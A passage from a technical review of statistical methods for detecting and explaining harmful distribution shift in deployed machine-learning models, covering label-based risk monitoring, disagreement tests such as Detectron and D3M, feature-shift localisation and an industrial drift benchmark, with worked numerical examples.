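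The ranking reversed when they defined harm as a loss of AUC. MMD on the features then had 43% less error than guessing the average, while the change in probabilities had 63% more. In a follow-up with two other types of network, MMD on the features beat guessing the average for the Brier score as well. The shifts were all artificial, and both original classifiers fell below the team's preset minimum AUC of 0.75, so the exact figures may not apply to a working hospital system.

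The rank correlation between the test statistic and the rise in the Brier score ranged from 0.22 to 0.74, depending on the statistic. A larger value is weak to moderate evidence of greater harm, at least for changes that degrade the image. It is probably most useful for comparing different strengths of one kind of change, such as mild and severe blur. Comparisons between different kinds of change are much less reliable. At the two hospitals in Guan and Zhou, MMD was about equally high, but the AUC fell at only one. Rotating the COIL-100 objects set off an alarm but did not reduce accuracy.

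## Can a test look for harmful shift directly?

A monitor can test the model's error rate itself, and so ignore a rotated object or a new processing time that does no harm. Let R_P and R_Q be the model's risk, meaning its average loss (for example its error rate), on reference and deployment data. The null hypothesis becomes

R_Q ≤ R_P + ε,

where ε is the largest rise in risk that the team will tolerate. Testing this is fairly easy with correct labels for new cases. Without labels, it requires assumptions that the new data can't confirm.

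### Tracking the risk with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two confidence bounds. Labelled reference cases that the model did not train on give an upper bound U on R_P. The labelled deployment cases give a lower bound L_t on R_Q, which the monitor updates after each case t. L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm when

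L_t > U + ε.

If both bounds hold, a harmless shift gives L_t ≤ R_Q ≤ R_P + ε ≤ U + ε, so the test raises no alarm. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.025, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires a bounded loss but holds for any kind of shift.

Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of 1,000 labelled reference cases. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate for a reference sample of that size. If ε is 5 points, L_t has to pass 10 + 2.5 + 5 = 17.5%. Their tightest confidence sequences come from betting, and L_t passes 17.5% once a gambler betting that the error rate is above 17.5% has multiplied the starting wealth by 1/0.025 = 40. The table gives approximate delays for a gambler who knows the best bet.

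| True error rate in deployment | Labelled cases before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 16% | no number is enough |
| 20% | 1,800 |
| 25% | 210 |
| 30% | 80 |

The team defines an error rate above 15% as harmful, so a rate of 16% is harmful. Detecting it would take a larger reference sample, which would narrow the 2.5-point margin.

It can be hard to tell by eye which shifts will harm a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave corrupted handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. With a tolerance of 10%, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though to a person this is arguably the mildest corruption they tried.

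If the deployment distribution keeps changing, L_t bounds the average risk since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk can hide a recent increase. For example, if the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average reaches 17.5% only after another 600 cases. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the risk has stayed below a fixed limit at every step. The gambler can then stake little while errors are rare and more once they become common. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) runs one confidence sequence forward from the first observation and another backward from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The detector's average run length is at least 1/(2α), where α is the error probability of each sequence.

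A model's stated probabilities can also become unreliable while its error rate stays the same. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) therefore monitors calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Its method, PITMonitor, converts each outcome into the probability the model gave to a value at or below it. If a model predicts a hospital stay of 5 days with a standard deviation of 1 day and the patient stays 7 days, the result is 0.98. For a perfectly calibrated model, these probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

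PITMonitor tests whether the distribution of a model's probability integral transforms has changed, regardless of how well calibrated the model was at the start. A model that always overestimates length of stay by two days raises no alarm, while a sudden improvement in calibration can raise one, so the team has to check whether calibration improved or worsened. In simulated regression streams, PITMonitor detected changes about as often as the strongest of seven standard drift detectors, but it took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the input space.

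### Stretching a few labels

Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many labels guessed by a second model. The "guessed loss" is the deployed model's loss when scored against those guesses. At each step, the estimated risk is

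η · (average guessed loss on unlabelled cases) + (average true loss on labelled cases) − η · (average guessed loss on labelled cases),

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

Suppose the deployed model's true error rate is 20%, but it disagrees with the second model on only 12% of cases because the two share many mistakes. With η = 1, the expected estimate is 12 + 20 − 12 = 20%. The guesses cancel on average, however bad they are, because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. This cancellation fails if the labelled cases are not a random sample, as when a hospital only learns the diagnoses of patients who come back.

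Good guesses make the estimate less noisy. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the best η multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between the true and guessed losses. Zhang and colleagues used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones per step. With those numbers, a correlation of 0.8 removes 60% of the variance and a correlation of 0.5 removes 23%. They set η using only earlier steps, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

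In one experiment, they gradually added noise to photographs until the risk passed its limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A monitor without labels raised no alarm. In another experiment, a language model began to receive questions that it couldn't answer, and its risk passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for labels alone. A better second model reduced the average alarm time, from 509 steps when a small language model supplied the guesses to 450 with GPT-4.1.

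These gains are modest. One reason may be that the combined estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, while an ordinary loss lies between 0 and 1, and a larger range widens the confidence sequence. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer to detect a harmful shift.

### What unlabelled data leave open

Garg and colleagues proved that unlabelled data don't determine a model's error rate without an assumption about p(y | x). A model could receive identical inputs at two hospitals and be always right at one and always wrong at the other. A monitor that uses only inputs and predictions would raise alarms at the second hospital only as often as it raises false alarms at the first.

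Assuming that p(y | x) hasn't changed helps only for inputs that also occur in the reference data. If 40% of images come from a new scanner unlike any in the reference, and the model is wrong on 10% of the other images, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Methods that work without labels therefore need a further assumption, usually that the model's uncertainty about an input indicates how likely its prediction is to be wrong.

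### Training models to disagree

A disagreement test asks whether other models could fit the reference data equally well and still contradict the deployed model on the new inputs. If they could, the reference data don't settle the right answers for those inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test called Detectron on this idea:

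1. Take the deployed classifier, its labelled training data and a small batch of N new inputs.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to predict the training labels correctly but to contradict the deployed classifier on the new inputs. Give each new input a weight of 1/(N + 1), so that contradicting the deployed classifier on all N counts for less than getting one more training example right.
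3. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to a total of five. Record the share of the N inputs on which any of them disagreed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 batches of N unseen reference inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of the reference shares.

Training stops early if a classifier's accuracy on unseen reference data falls by more than 5%, because otherwise the classifier could learn to disagree about anything. A variant averages the predictions of all the classifiers, computes how uncertain the average is for each input, and compares these uncertainties between the two batches with a KS test. Ginsberg and colleagues call this the entropy version and recommend it for maximum power.

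Detectron needs the training data and several rounds of training for each new batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, D3M, that needs neither. The last layer of a D3M classifier outputs a probability distribution over its class scores instead of a single set of scores. Drawing from this distribution many times gives many alternative sets of predictions for a batch. The test statistic is the largest share of the batch on which any one set disagrees with the classifier's average prediction. D3M records this statistic for many reference batches before deployment, then raises an alarm if a new batch's statistic exceeds a high percentile of the recorded values.

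The table gives the share of shifts detected. Camelyon17 contains lymph node slides from several hospitals, and the heart disease records come from several health systems.

| Shift | New inputs | Detectron | Detectron, entropy version | D3M | Deep kernel MMD | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
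| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Heart disease records | 10 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

Detectron's power with 50 photographs is high compared with that of the deep kernel test described earlier, which needed about 2,000 from CIFAR-10.1 to detect the same shift 74% of the time. Detectron can use everything the classifier learned from its labelled training set, while a two-sample test has almost no prior learning to use. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) favours Detectron for samples of fewer than 100, partly because it needs little tuning.

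The comparison between D3M and Detectron is not entirely fair. Nguyen and colleagues ran D3M at level 0.10, but their figures for Detectron exactly match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at level 0.05, and they left out the stronger entropy version of Detectron. D3M's results also varied a great deal between training runs. With 50 heart disease records, the standard deviation of its detection rate was 0.33.

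All three shifts lower accuracy, so the table doesn't show whether either method ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues checked this with a model that predicts death within two weeks of hospital admission. They trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from later six-month periods, when its performance barely fell. D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data that included older patients, its performance dropped clearly and every method detected the shift.

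### When disagreement misleads

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. It defines a shift as harmful if some model that is accurate on the reference data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the reference data. Let ξ be the largest such rise in disagreement and e the deployed model's error rate on the reference data. Detecting the shift takes a number of new inputs roughly proportional to 1/(ξ − 2e)². With e = 10%, a rise of 30 points needs nine times as many inputs as a rise of 50 points.

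Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can fail at any sample size. If the accurate alternatives can disagree with the deployed model at least as much on reference data as on new data, the test's power stays close to its false alarm rate. A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives match its accuracy.

These tests can also miss a harmful covariate shift, because models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the deployed model and all its alternatives predict disease whenever a blood marker is above some cut-off. In the reference data, the marker runs from 0 to 10, and patients above 5 have the disease. Readings above 20 come only from contaminated samples of healthy patients, but the reference data contain none. If every new reading is above 20, all the models wrongly predict disease, so they never disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge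 that Detectron may miss harmful shifts when the type of model is too simple for the task.

The tests can also raise a false alarm when the model is flexible. For example, the deployed model may happen to read images from a new scanner correctly, but the tests would still raise an alarm if another model that fits the old images equally well reads the new ones differently.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

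Disagreement tests can signal a harmful shift, but they don't estimate the model's error rate. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, uses the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new data. Suppose a model is right for 90% of its labelled reference cases. The threshold is set at the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If 80% of the new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Across several kinds of shift, including artificial corruptions and new subpopulations, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

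With 1,000 new cases, the sampling error in the 80% is only about 2.5 points either way. That margin does not cover a change in the relation between confidence and accuracy, which the method assumes is stable. Suppose all the reference X-rays from one ward carry a corner mark, and nearly all of that ward's patients are seriously ill. The model may learn to treat the mark as a sign of illness. If the hospital then starts putting the mark on every X-ray, the model will confidently classify healthy patients as ill, and the estimated accuracy may even rise.

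### Predicting the model's errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input. These predictions are often too poor to replace true errors in the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. Using labelled reference data, it picks one cut-off for the true error and another for the predicted error, to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags to at most 20% of all flagged cases.

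Suppose 10% of reference cases have large errors, and the second model flags 6.5% of all reference cases correctly and 1.5% falsely, or 8% in total. If the flagged share rises to 15% in deployment and false flags have not become more common, at least 15 − 1.5 = 13.5% of the new cases have large errors. A confidence sequence accounts for sampling error and repeated checks. The more powerful of the two versions compares the 13.5% with the 6.5% of reference cases that were correctly flagged, instead of with the full 10%, so it can also raise an alarm when errors become easier to predict without becoming more common.

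In experiments on four tabular datasets, Amoukou and colleagues removed groups of cases from the training data and reintroduced them in deployment. The table compares their method with the simpler one that averages the predicted errors. It also covers income models they trained on each US state's 2014 census data and applied to other states and years.

| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
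|---|---|---|---|
| Groups removed and reintroduced | Large errors | 83% | 11% |
| Groups removed and reintroduced | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census, other states and years | Large errors | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census, other states and years | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

On the census data, the shift began at observation 3,300 and the alarm came on average at observation 3,727, a delay of about 430 observations. The method still missed more than half of the harmful shifts. Concept shift may be one reason, because an error predictor can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs. Namkoong found that concept shift caused most large drops in performance between populations of this kind.

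The false alarm guarantee depends on false flags staying at or below their reference rate. Suppose the second model has learned to flag portable X-rays as hard to read, because those in the reference data came from very ill patients. If the hospital starts screening healthy staff with the portable machine, false flags will become more common even though the deployed model reads nearly every image correctly.

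### Telling a faulty pipeline from a changed population

The same change in recorded inputs can have different effects depending on its cause. In the earlier intensive care example, the share of patients with a high marker fell from 50% to 20%, and the model's error rate fell from 10% to 7%. Now suppose that the patients haven't changed, but a failed database lookup records 60% of the high markers as low. The recorded share again falls from 50% to 20%, but 30% of all patients now have a high marker recorded as low. The model predicts that none of them need intensive care, when 85% of them do, and its error rate rises to 31%. Reweighting the reference data to match the recorded markers would give an estimated error rate of 7% in both cases.

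Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music streaming subscription. They lowered recorded activity by adding more inactive users, replacing half of the activity records with zeros, or both. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Reweighting assumes that the users changed. Optimal transport moves the reference inputs to match the new ones but keeps their labels, so it assumes that only the records changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

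| Cause of the fall in activity | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed database lookup | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both causes were present, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore use information from outside the inputs, such as a log of which lookups failed or how old each table is. They reproduce the observed faults on labelled reference data, adjust those data for the change in population and measure the model's performance on the result. They then repeat the test without one of the faults to estimate how much repairing it would help. In the intensive care example, deleting 60% of the high markers from the reference data would reveal the 31% error rate and show that a repair would return it to 10%. In their experiments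 on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both kinds of estimate.

The approach works only for faults that the pipeline records. If a laboratory changes its units without telling anyone, the logs look normal and the method treats the fault as a change in the patients. The approach also assumes that the true relation between inputs and labels is stable. Checking a few labels would resolve the intensive care example without either assumption. The hospital could check the outcomes of 20 random patients and reject the 7% estimate if the model was wrong for at least four. If the error rate really were 7%, this test would reject it less than 5% of the time, and it would detect an error rate of 31% about 91% of the time.

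## Which features or groups have changed?

After an alarm, a hospital needs to know which measurements or groups of patients have changed. Testing each feature separately and listing the ones with small p-values can produce a long list when there was only one change, or an empty list when there is a serious problem.

### Why one test per feature misleads

Suppose the ages and blood pressures of a hospital's patients are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. If new patients are one standard deviation older on average, their average blood pressure is 0.8 standard deviations higher. With enough data, separate tests flag both features, along with any others that depend on age, even though blood pressure at a given age has not changed.

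Now suppose the patients stay the same, but a software error reverses the sign of the stored blood pressure. The correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8, but each feature's own distribution stays the same, so no test on a single feature can detect the change at any sample size. A classifier that uses both features can identify the source of a record with 80% accuracy, because the two values have the same sign in 80% of reference records and only 20% of deployment records.

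A test of each feature given the other does detect the flip. The table shows which distributions change in this case and two others.

| Cause | Age | Blood pressure | Age given blood pressure | Blood pressure given age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients get older | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Blood pressure cuff reads too high | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Sign error | same | same | changes | changes |

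Conditional tests are not always better. They correctly leave blood pressure off the list when patients get older, but they wrongly add age when the cuff is faulty, because patients with a given reading are now younger on average. With the sign error, it is impossible to determine from these two features alone which one is wrong, because reversing the sign of age would produce the same data.

A third feature can show which of the two features changed. Suppose arterial stiffness has a correlation of 0.8 with both age and blood pressure. After the sign error in blood pressure, all three conditional distributions change, but blood pressure's changes the most. Its conditional mean typically changes by 3.1 times the spread around it, compared with 1.7 times for each of the others. Removing blood pressure from the data also removes the shift, while removing either of the other features leaves a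 flipped correlation.

### Finding the feature that changed

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, consider an attacker who takes over one sensor in a network and replays its old readings. The replayed values have the right distribution on their own but no longer fit the other sensors' readings. The test therefore checks whether each sensor's distribution given all the others has changed, using a Bonferroni correction. If any change is significant, the test identifies the sensor with the largest statistic as the compromised one.

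Estimating a conditional distribution for every sensor takes a lot of computation. The fastest version fits a normal distribution to each sample and compares the gradients of the two log densities. The component of the gradient for sensor j depends only on that sensor's distribution given the others, so a single gradient is enough to check every sensor. In simulations, this version took 0.04 seconds per test, compared with 2.2 seconds for one based on nearest neighbours.

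The table shows the results for attacks that tampered with one of 25 sensors. Recall is the share of attacks for which the test identified the right sensor, and precision is the share of alarms that identified the right sensor. The team measured the dependence between sensors as mutual information. The second column converts this into the share of a sensor's variance that the other sensors would explain if all the readings were normally distributed.

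| Mutual information | Variance explained by other sensors | Precision | Recall | Recall of separate KS tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Locating the tampered sensors takes more data than detecting the attack. In one simulated stream with three tampered sensors, the test located 21% of them using windows of 200 readings and 76% using windows of 1,000.

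Attacks were much harder to detect and locate with real sensors. Household energy readings drift naturally, so the ordinary threshold flagged every batch. When Kulinski and colleagues allowed for this drift by setting the threshold from contiguous stretches of clean data, the test detected only 9% of the attacks. A more flexible density model detected 63% but identified the right sensor in only 4%. After the team removed the drift by shuffling the readings in time, the simpler model located 96%. The method therefore seems best suited to stable systems with strongly related sensors.

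Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, use the other clue, that removing the right features removes the shift. Their method, DataFix, works as follows:

1. Train a random forest to distinguish reference from deployment records, and measure its accuracy on held-out records.
2. Rank the features by their importance to the forest and remove the top ones, taking more when the accuracy is high.
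3. Retrain and repeat until the accuracy falls to about 51%, half the features are gone or no feature qualifies for removal.
4. Plot the remaining shift against the number of features removed, and keep only the removals before the curve flattens.

DataFix, a method for finding which features have changed, was tested on datasets with 8 to 198,473 features, using ten kinds of corruption. Methods that score features one at a time failed completely when only correlations changed, while DataFix still found the corrupted features. It had the best overall balance of precision and recall for nine of the ten kinds, though it did less well on the datasets with the most features. DataFix assumes that fewer than half the features have changed.

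DataFix can also replace the flagged values with ones that look like reference data. This makes sense for a broken sensor, but if patients really have higher blood pressure, the replacement would erase a true change from their records.

### From unusual examples to test locations

When the inputs are images or text, a list of changed pixels or embedding coordinates explains little. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the held-out examples that a domain classifier labels most confidently, which revealed the tilted sixes in MNIST. In the sign error example, a patient one standard deviation older than average with blood pressure one standard deviation below average has a 99% probability of coming from deployment. A person still has to work out what the top examples have in common, and they may not represent the rest of the shift.

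*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* finds each held-out point's k nearest neighbours in a balanced sample and tests whether the share from deployment differs from half. If 35 of 50 neighbours come from deployment, the p-value is 0.007. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, a Bonferroni correction at level 0.05 would require a p-value of 0.00005 or less. The paper instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. At the same level, if 200 of the 1,000 p-values are at or below 0.01, all 200 count as findings. Overlapping neighbourhoods give dependent p-values, so this limit may not hold exactly.

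The witness function of MMD also shows where two samples differ, but nobody can plot it in 2,000 dimensions, and its peaks may lie where the estimate is noisy. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, therefore search for a few points, called test locations, where the difference is large relative to the noise. For a single location v, the statistic is

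n · (average of k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v))² / (variance of k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v)).

If P = Q, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The method chooses v and the kernel width on half of the data and runs the test on the other half.

They used it on the conference papers described earlier, with 2,000 word frequencies per paper. In the comparison of Bayesian and deep learning papers, the power at level 0.01 was 0.95 with an optimised location, 0.03 with a random one and 0.91 for quadratic-time MMD. In the comparison of Bayesian and neuroscience papers, the word stems that most often ranked in the top five over 500 random splits were "spike", "markov", "cortex", "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb". Most of these clearly belong to one of the two fields, but "iii" looks like noise. The ranking also doesn't show which group uses a word more. On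 photographs of faces, the average location emphasised the nose, upper lip and smile lines.

*Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) extends test locations to comparisons of outcomes under two treatments.

### Describing the shift as a movement

Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift by a map that moves reference points to where the deployment points are. The cheapest such map, by average squared distance moved, can be too complicated to understand, so they restrict it. One version moves points along only k features. Another divides the data into k clusters and moves each cluster by a fixed amount. They score a map T by

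1 − W²(T(P), Q) / W²(P, Q),

where W² is the average squared distance of the cheapest movement between two distributions. A score of 1 means that the map accounts for the whole shift.

In US census data, women were on average 20 percentage points less likely than men to earn over $50,000. A map with four clusters showed that the gap was widest among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share earning that much fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. The shift between online comments about women and comments about men was harder to summarise. Changing the average frequency of ten words explained only 2.8% of it, and letting the change vary from comment to comment explained 16.8%.

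The map that moves records the least may not match the change that actually happened. In the sign error example, the true change moves records by an average squared distance of 4. The least-movement map moves them by only 1.6, and it alters both age and blood pressure. The version that moves k features picks those whose means differ most, but here neither feature's mean differs. The result also depends on units, since measuring age in months instead of years makes the same change in age count as a larger distance. Kulinski and Inouye warn against reading their maps as causes.

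### Descriptions in words

A sentence describing how two samples differ can be easier to use than a map of the differences. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) searches for a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of texts in one sample than in the other. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds a goal from the user, so the search can skip irrelevant differences. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) instead compares human and machine-generated texts on fixed attributes, such as formal language and a neutral tone.

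Recent work has moved to images. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares the content of datasets with millions of images, and *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) describes how sets of driving scenes differ.

A proposed sentence is only a hypothesis, but it is easy to test because each text or image can be labeled yes or no, depending on whether the sentence is true of it. Suppose a language model proposes 40 sentences, and one of them is true of 12% of 500 fresh reference texts and 20% of 500 fresh deployment texts. The p-value is about 0.0006, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The result can still be misleading if the model that assigns the labels is biased toward yes for long texts, because a change in length will then look like a change in content.

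### Searching for the affected group

When labels are available, a hospital can search for patients for whom the model has become less accurate, but checking many groups produces false findings. Suppose the model's error rate is still 10% for everyone, and the hospital checks 1,000 separate groups of 100 patients. The worst group will typically have an error rate of about 20% by chance.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, correct for this by splitting the data. Their method, SHIFT, uses one part to predict how much the error rises for each kind of patient and to propose a group where the rise exceeds a tolerance τ. It then tests that group on the other part. The user also sets a minimum group size. SHIFT tests separately for harm from covariate shift and from concept shift.

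In a simulation where concept shift affected only one subgroup, SHIFT had a power of 0.56 with 8,000 points from each distribution, compared with 0.26 for a kernel test of conditional independence and 0.06 for MMD. These figures are rough because they come from only 25 simulated datasets. Identifying exactly who belonged to the subgroup was harder than detecting that it existed, especially under covariate shift.

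In one case study, a model trained on Nebraska data to predict public health insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy when applied to Louisiana. It lost 19.4 points in the group that SHIFT found, which made up about half of the Louisiana sample. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, but made predictions worse for some people outside that group. Updating the model only for the group, using only demographic features, raised the AUC to 0.75, though the confidence intervals for 0.73 and 0.75 overlap.

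*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents a method for finding groups in which two populations differ. On synthetic data, the method recovered the true groups well, while ordinary subgroup searches, which aren't designed to compare two populations, did poorly.

### Which change lowered the accuracy?

Several things may have changed at once, and their combined effect on a model may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier intensive care example, the error rate rose from 10% to 13% when only high markers became more common, to 30% with the new drug alone, and to 45% with both.

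The new mix of patients adds 3 points if it is introduced before the drug and 15 if it is introduced after. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's contribution over every order. It assigns 9 of the 35 points to the mix and 26 to the drug. Comparing the old and new relations on shared patients gave a similar result, 27 points for the drug.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply this rule to the parts of a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Each part is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. To estimate the model's performance when only some parts have changed, they reweight labelled reference data by density ratios. This requires labelled deployment data too.

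Researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the US Midwest and applied it to 250 patients in the South. Their attribution method found that the difference in age distribution accounted for 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score. This was a known change, because the team had deliberately removed older patients from the Midwest data. Adding older patients back to the training data reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients. On tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to covariate shift, whereas concept shift dominated in Namkoong's tables.

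The answer depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which the model's loss rises by the same amount. In one, x causes y and the distribution of x changes, so the whole increase should be attributed to x. In the other, y causes x and the increase should be attributed to y. Data alone generally can't establish the direction of causation. When the arrow was reversed, their method still accounted for the full loss, but it divided the loss between both parts when only one had changed. A team that is unsure of the graph can repeat the analysis with each plausible version and act on the conclusions that hold in all of them.

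Without labels, a team can at least find out which inputs have changed the model's behaviour. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calculates how much each feature contributes to each prediction, often using Shapley values again, and runs a classifier two-sample test on these contributions. The test ignores features that the model doesn't use. It can also detect changes that cancel out in the model's output. For example, if a model adds two features and one rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, the output stays the same but both contributions change. Like any test without labels, it would miss the new drug.

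### When to trust an explanation

A ranking of features always has a top entry, even when nothing has changed. Running the whole method on pairs of samples from the reference data shows the results it produces when there is no shift.

Repeating the analysis on resampled data shows whether the ranking is stable. A ranking can be unstable even when the explanation is right. If the records contain two nearly identical blood pressure readings, each may come top about half the time, and the team should treat them as one feature. A stable ranking can also be misleading, because every resample reflects the chance differences in the original batch, and only fresh data can rule those out.

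Some methods flag more possible explanations when there is less evidence. After Singh and colleagues find a harmed group, they test whether a change in one or a few features is enough to explain the harm, and flag every explanation that the test fails to reject. With a small sample, the test rejects few explanations, so they flag many.

The most convincing way to check a suspected cause is to fix it and run the test again. In their second case study, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in the group that SHIFT found. The main suspected cause was the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the team corrected the extraction, the test no longer detected a group significantly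 harmed by covariate shift.

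## How do these tests perform in real deployments?

Real deployments have problems that benchmark experiments leave out, such as identifier columns, fields that are always zero and suppliers who change a model without notice. Tests are also hard to evaluate in deployment, because calculating a detection rate requires knowing when the data changed. One large study got around this by adding artificial drift to a company's real data.

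### Artificial drift in 137.5 million real rows

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, written mostly by engineers at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, uses a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the company's live recommendation system. Each row describes a collection of products and its similarity to a seed item. The table has no usable outcome column, so the engineers invented a label. At first the label was 1 if the collection had any visual similarity to the seed item, and later it moved towards a rule based on text similarity. The other columns stayed the same, so there was no shift for an input-only monitor to detect.

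The engineers divided the data into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows each and compared each bucket with a fixed reference sample on 11 columns, including the label. Strong drift, once fully set in, changed 26% of the labels in a bucket, and weak drift changed 1.4%. The table shows the share of buckets that triggered an alarm, averaged over sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift.

| Test | Strong drift | Weak drift | No added drift |
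|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random Fourier features | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance (average movement along random directions) | 82.7% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| MMD with the full Gaussian kernel, on 3,000 rows | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Separate KS tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The KS tests raised an alarm every time, and the alarms came from two identifier columns, one of which had 5.9 million distinct values. To save computation, the engineers compared the first 10,000 reference rows with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket. On the identifier columns, the KS statistic between these samples was about 0.20 whether or not the labels had changed, above the corrected threshold of about 0.02 for those sample sizes. The engineers didn't repeat the test with random samples or without the identifiers, so the cause could be the columns, the sampling or both. The code seems sound, because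 when they repeated the image experiments from *Failing Loudly*, their detection rates differed from the published ones by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points.

The 3.2% false alarm rate for random-feature MMD comes from one bucket per scenario, almost certainly the same one each time. That bucket had no added drift, but its collections were 19% larger than those in the reference sample and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, so the alarm was arguably correct. The engineers had set the threshold using the undrifted buckets of one scenario, including this bucket, so the rate is not an independent check on that threshold.

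Weak drift changed one eighteenth as many labels as strong drift. Since MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of labels changed, the signal was 324 times smaller. Even buckets with millions of rows couldn't offset this, because the reference sample had only 100,000 rows. The figures for strong drift are rough because each scenario ran only once. For sudden drift, the test flagged 20 of 21 buckets, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 99% for the detection rate.

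### Monitoring libraries with their usual settings

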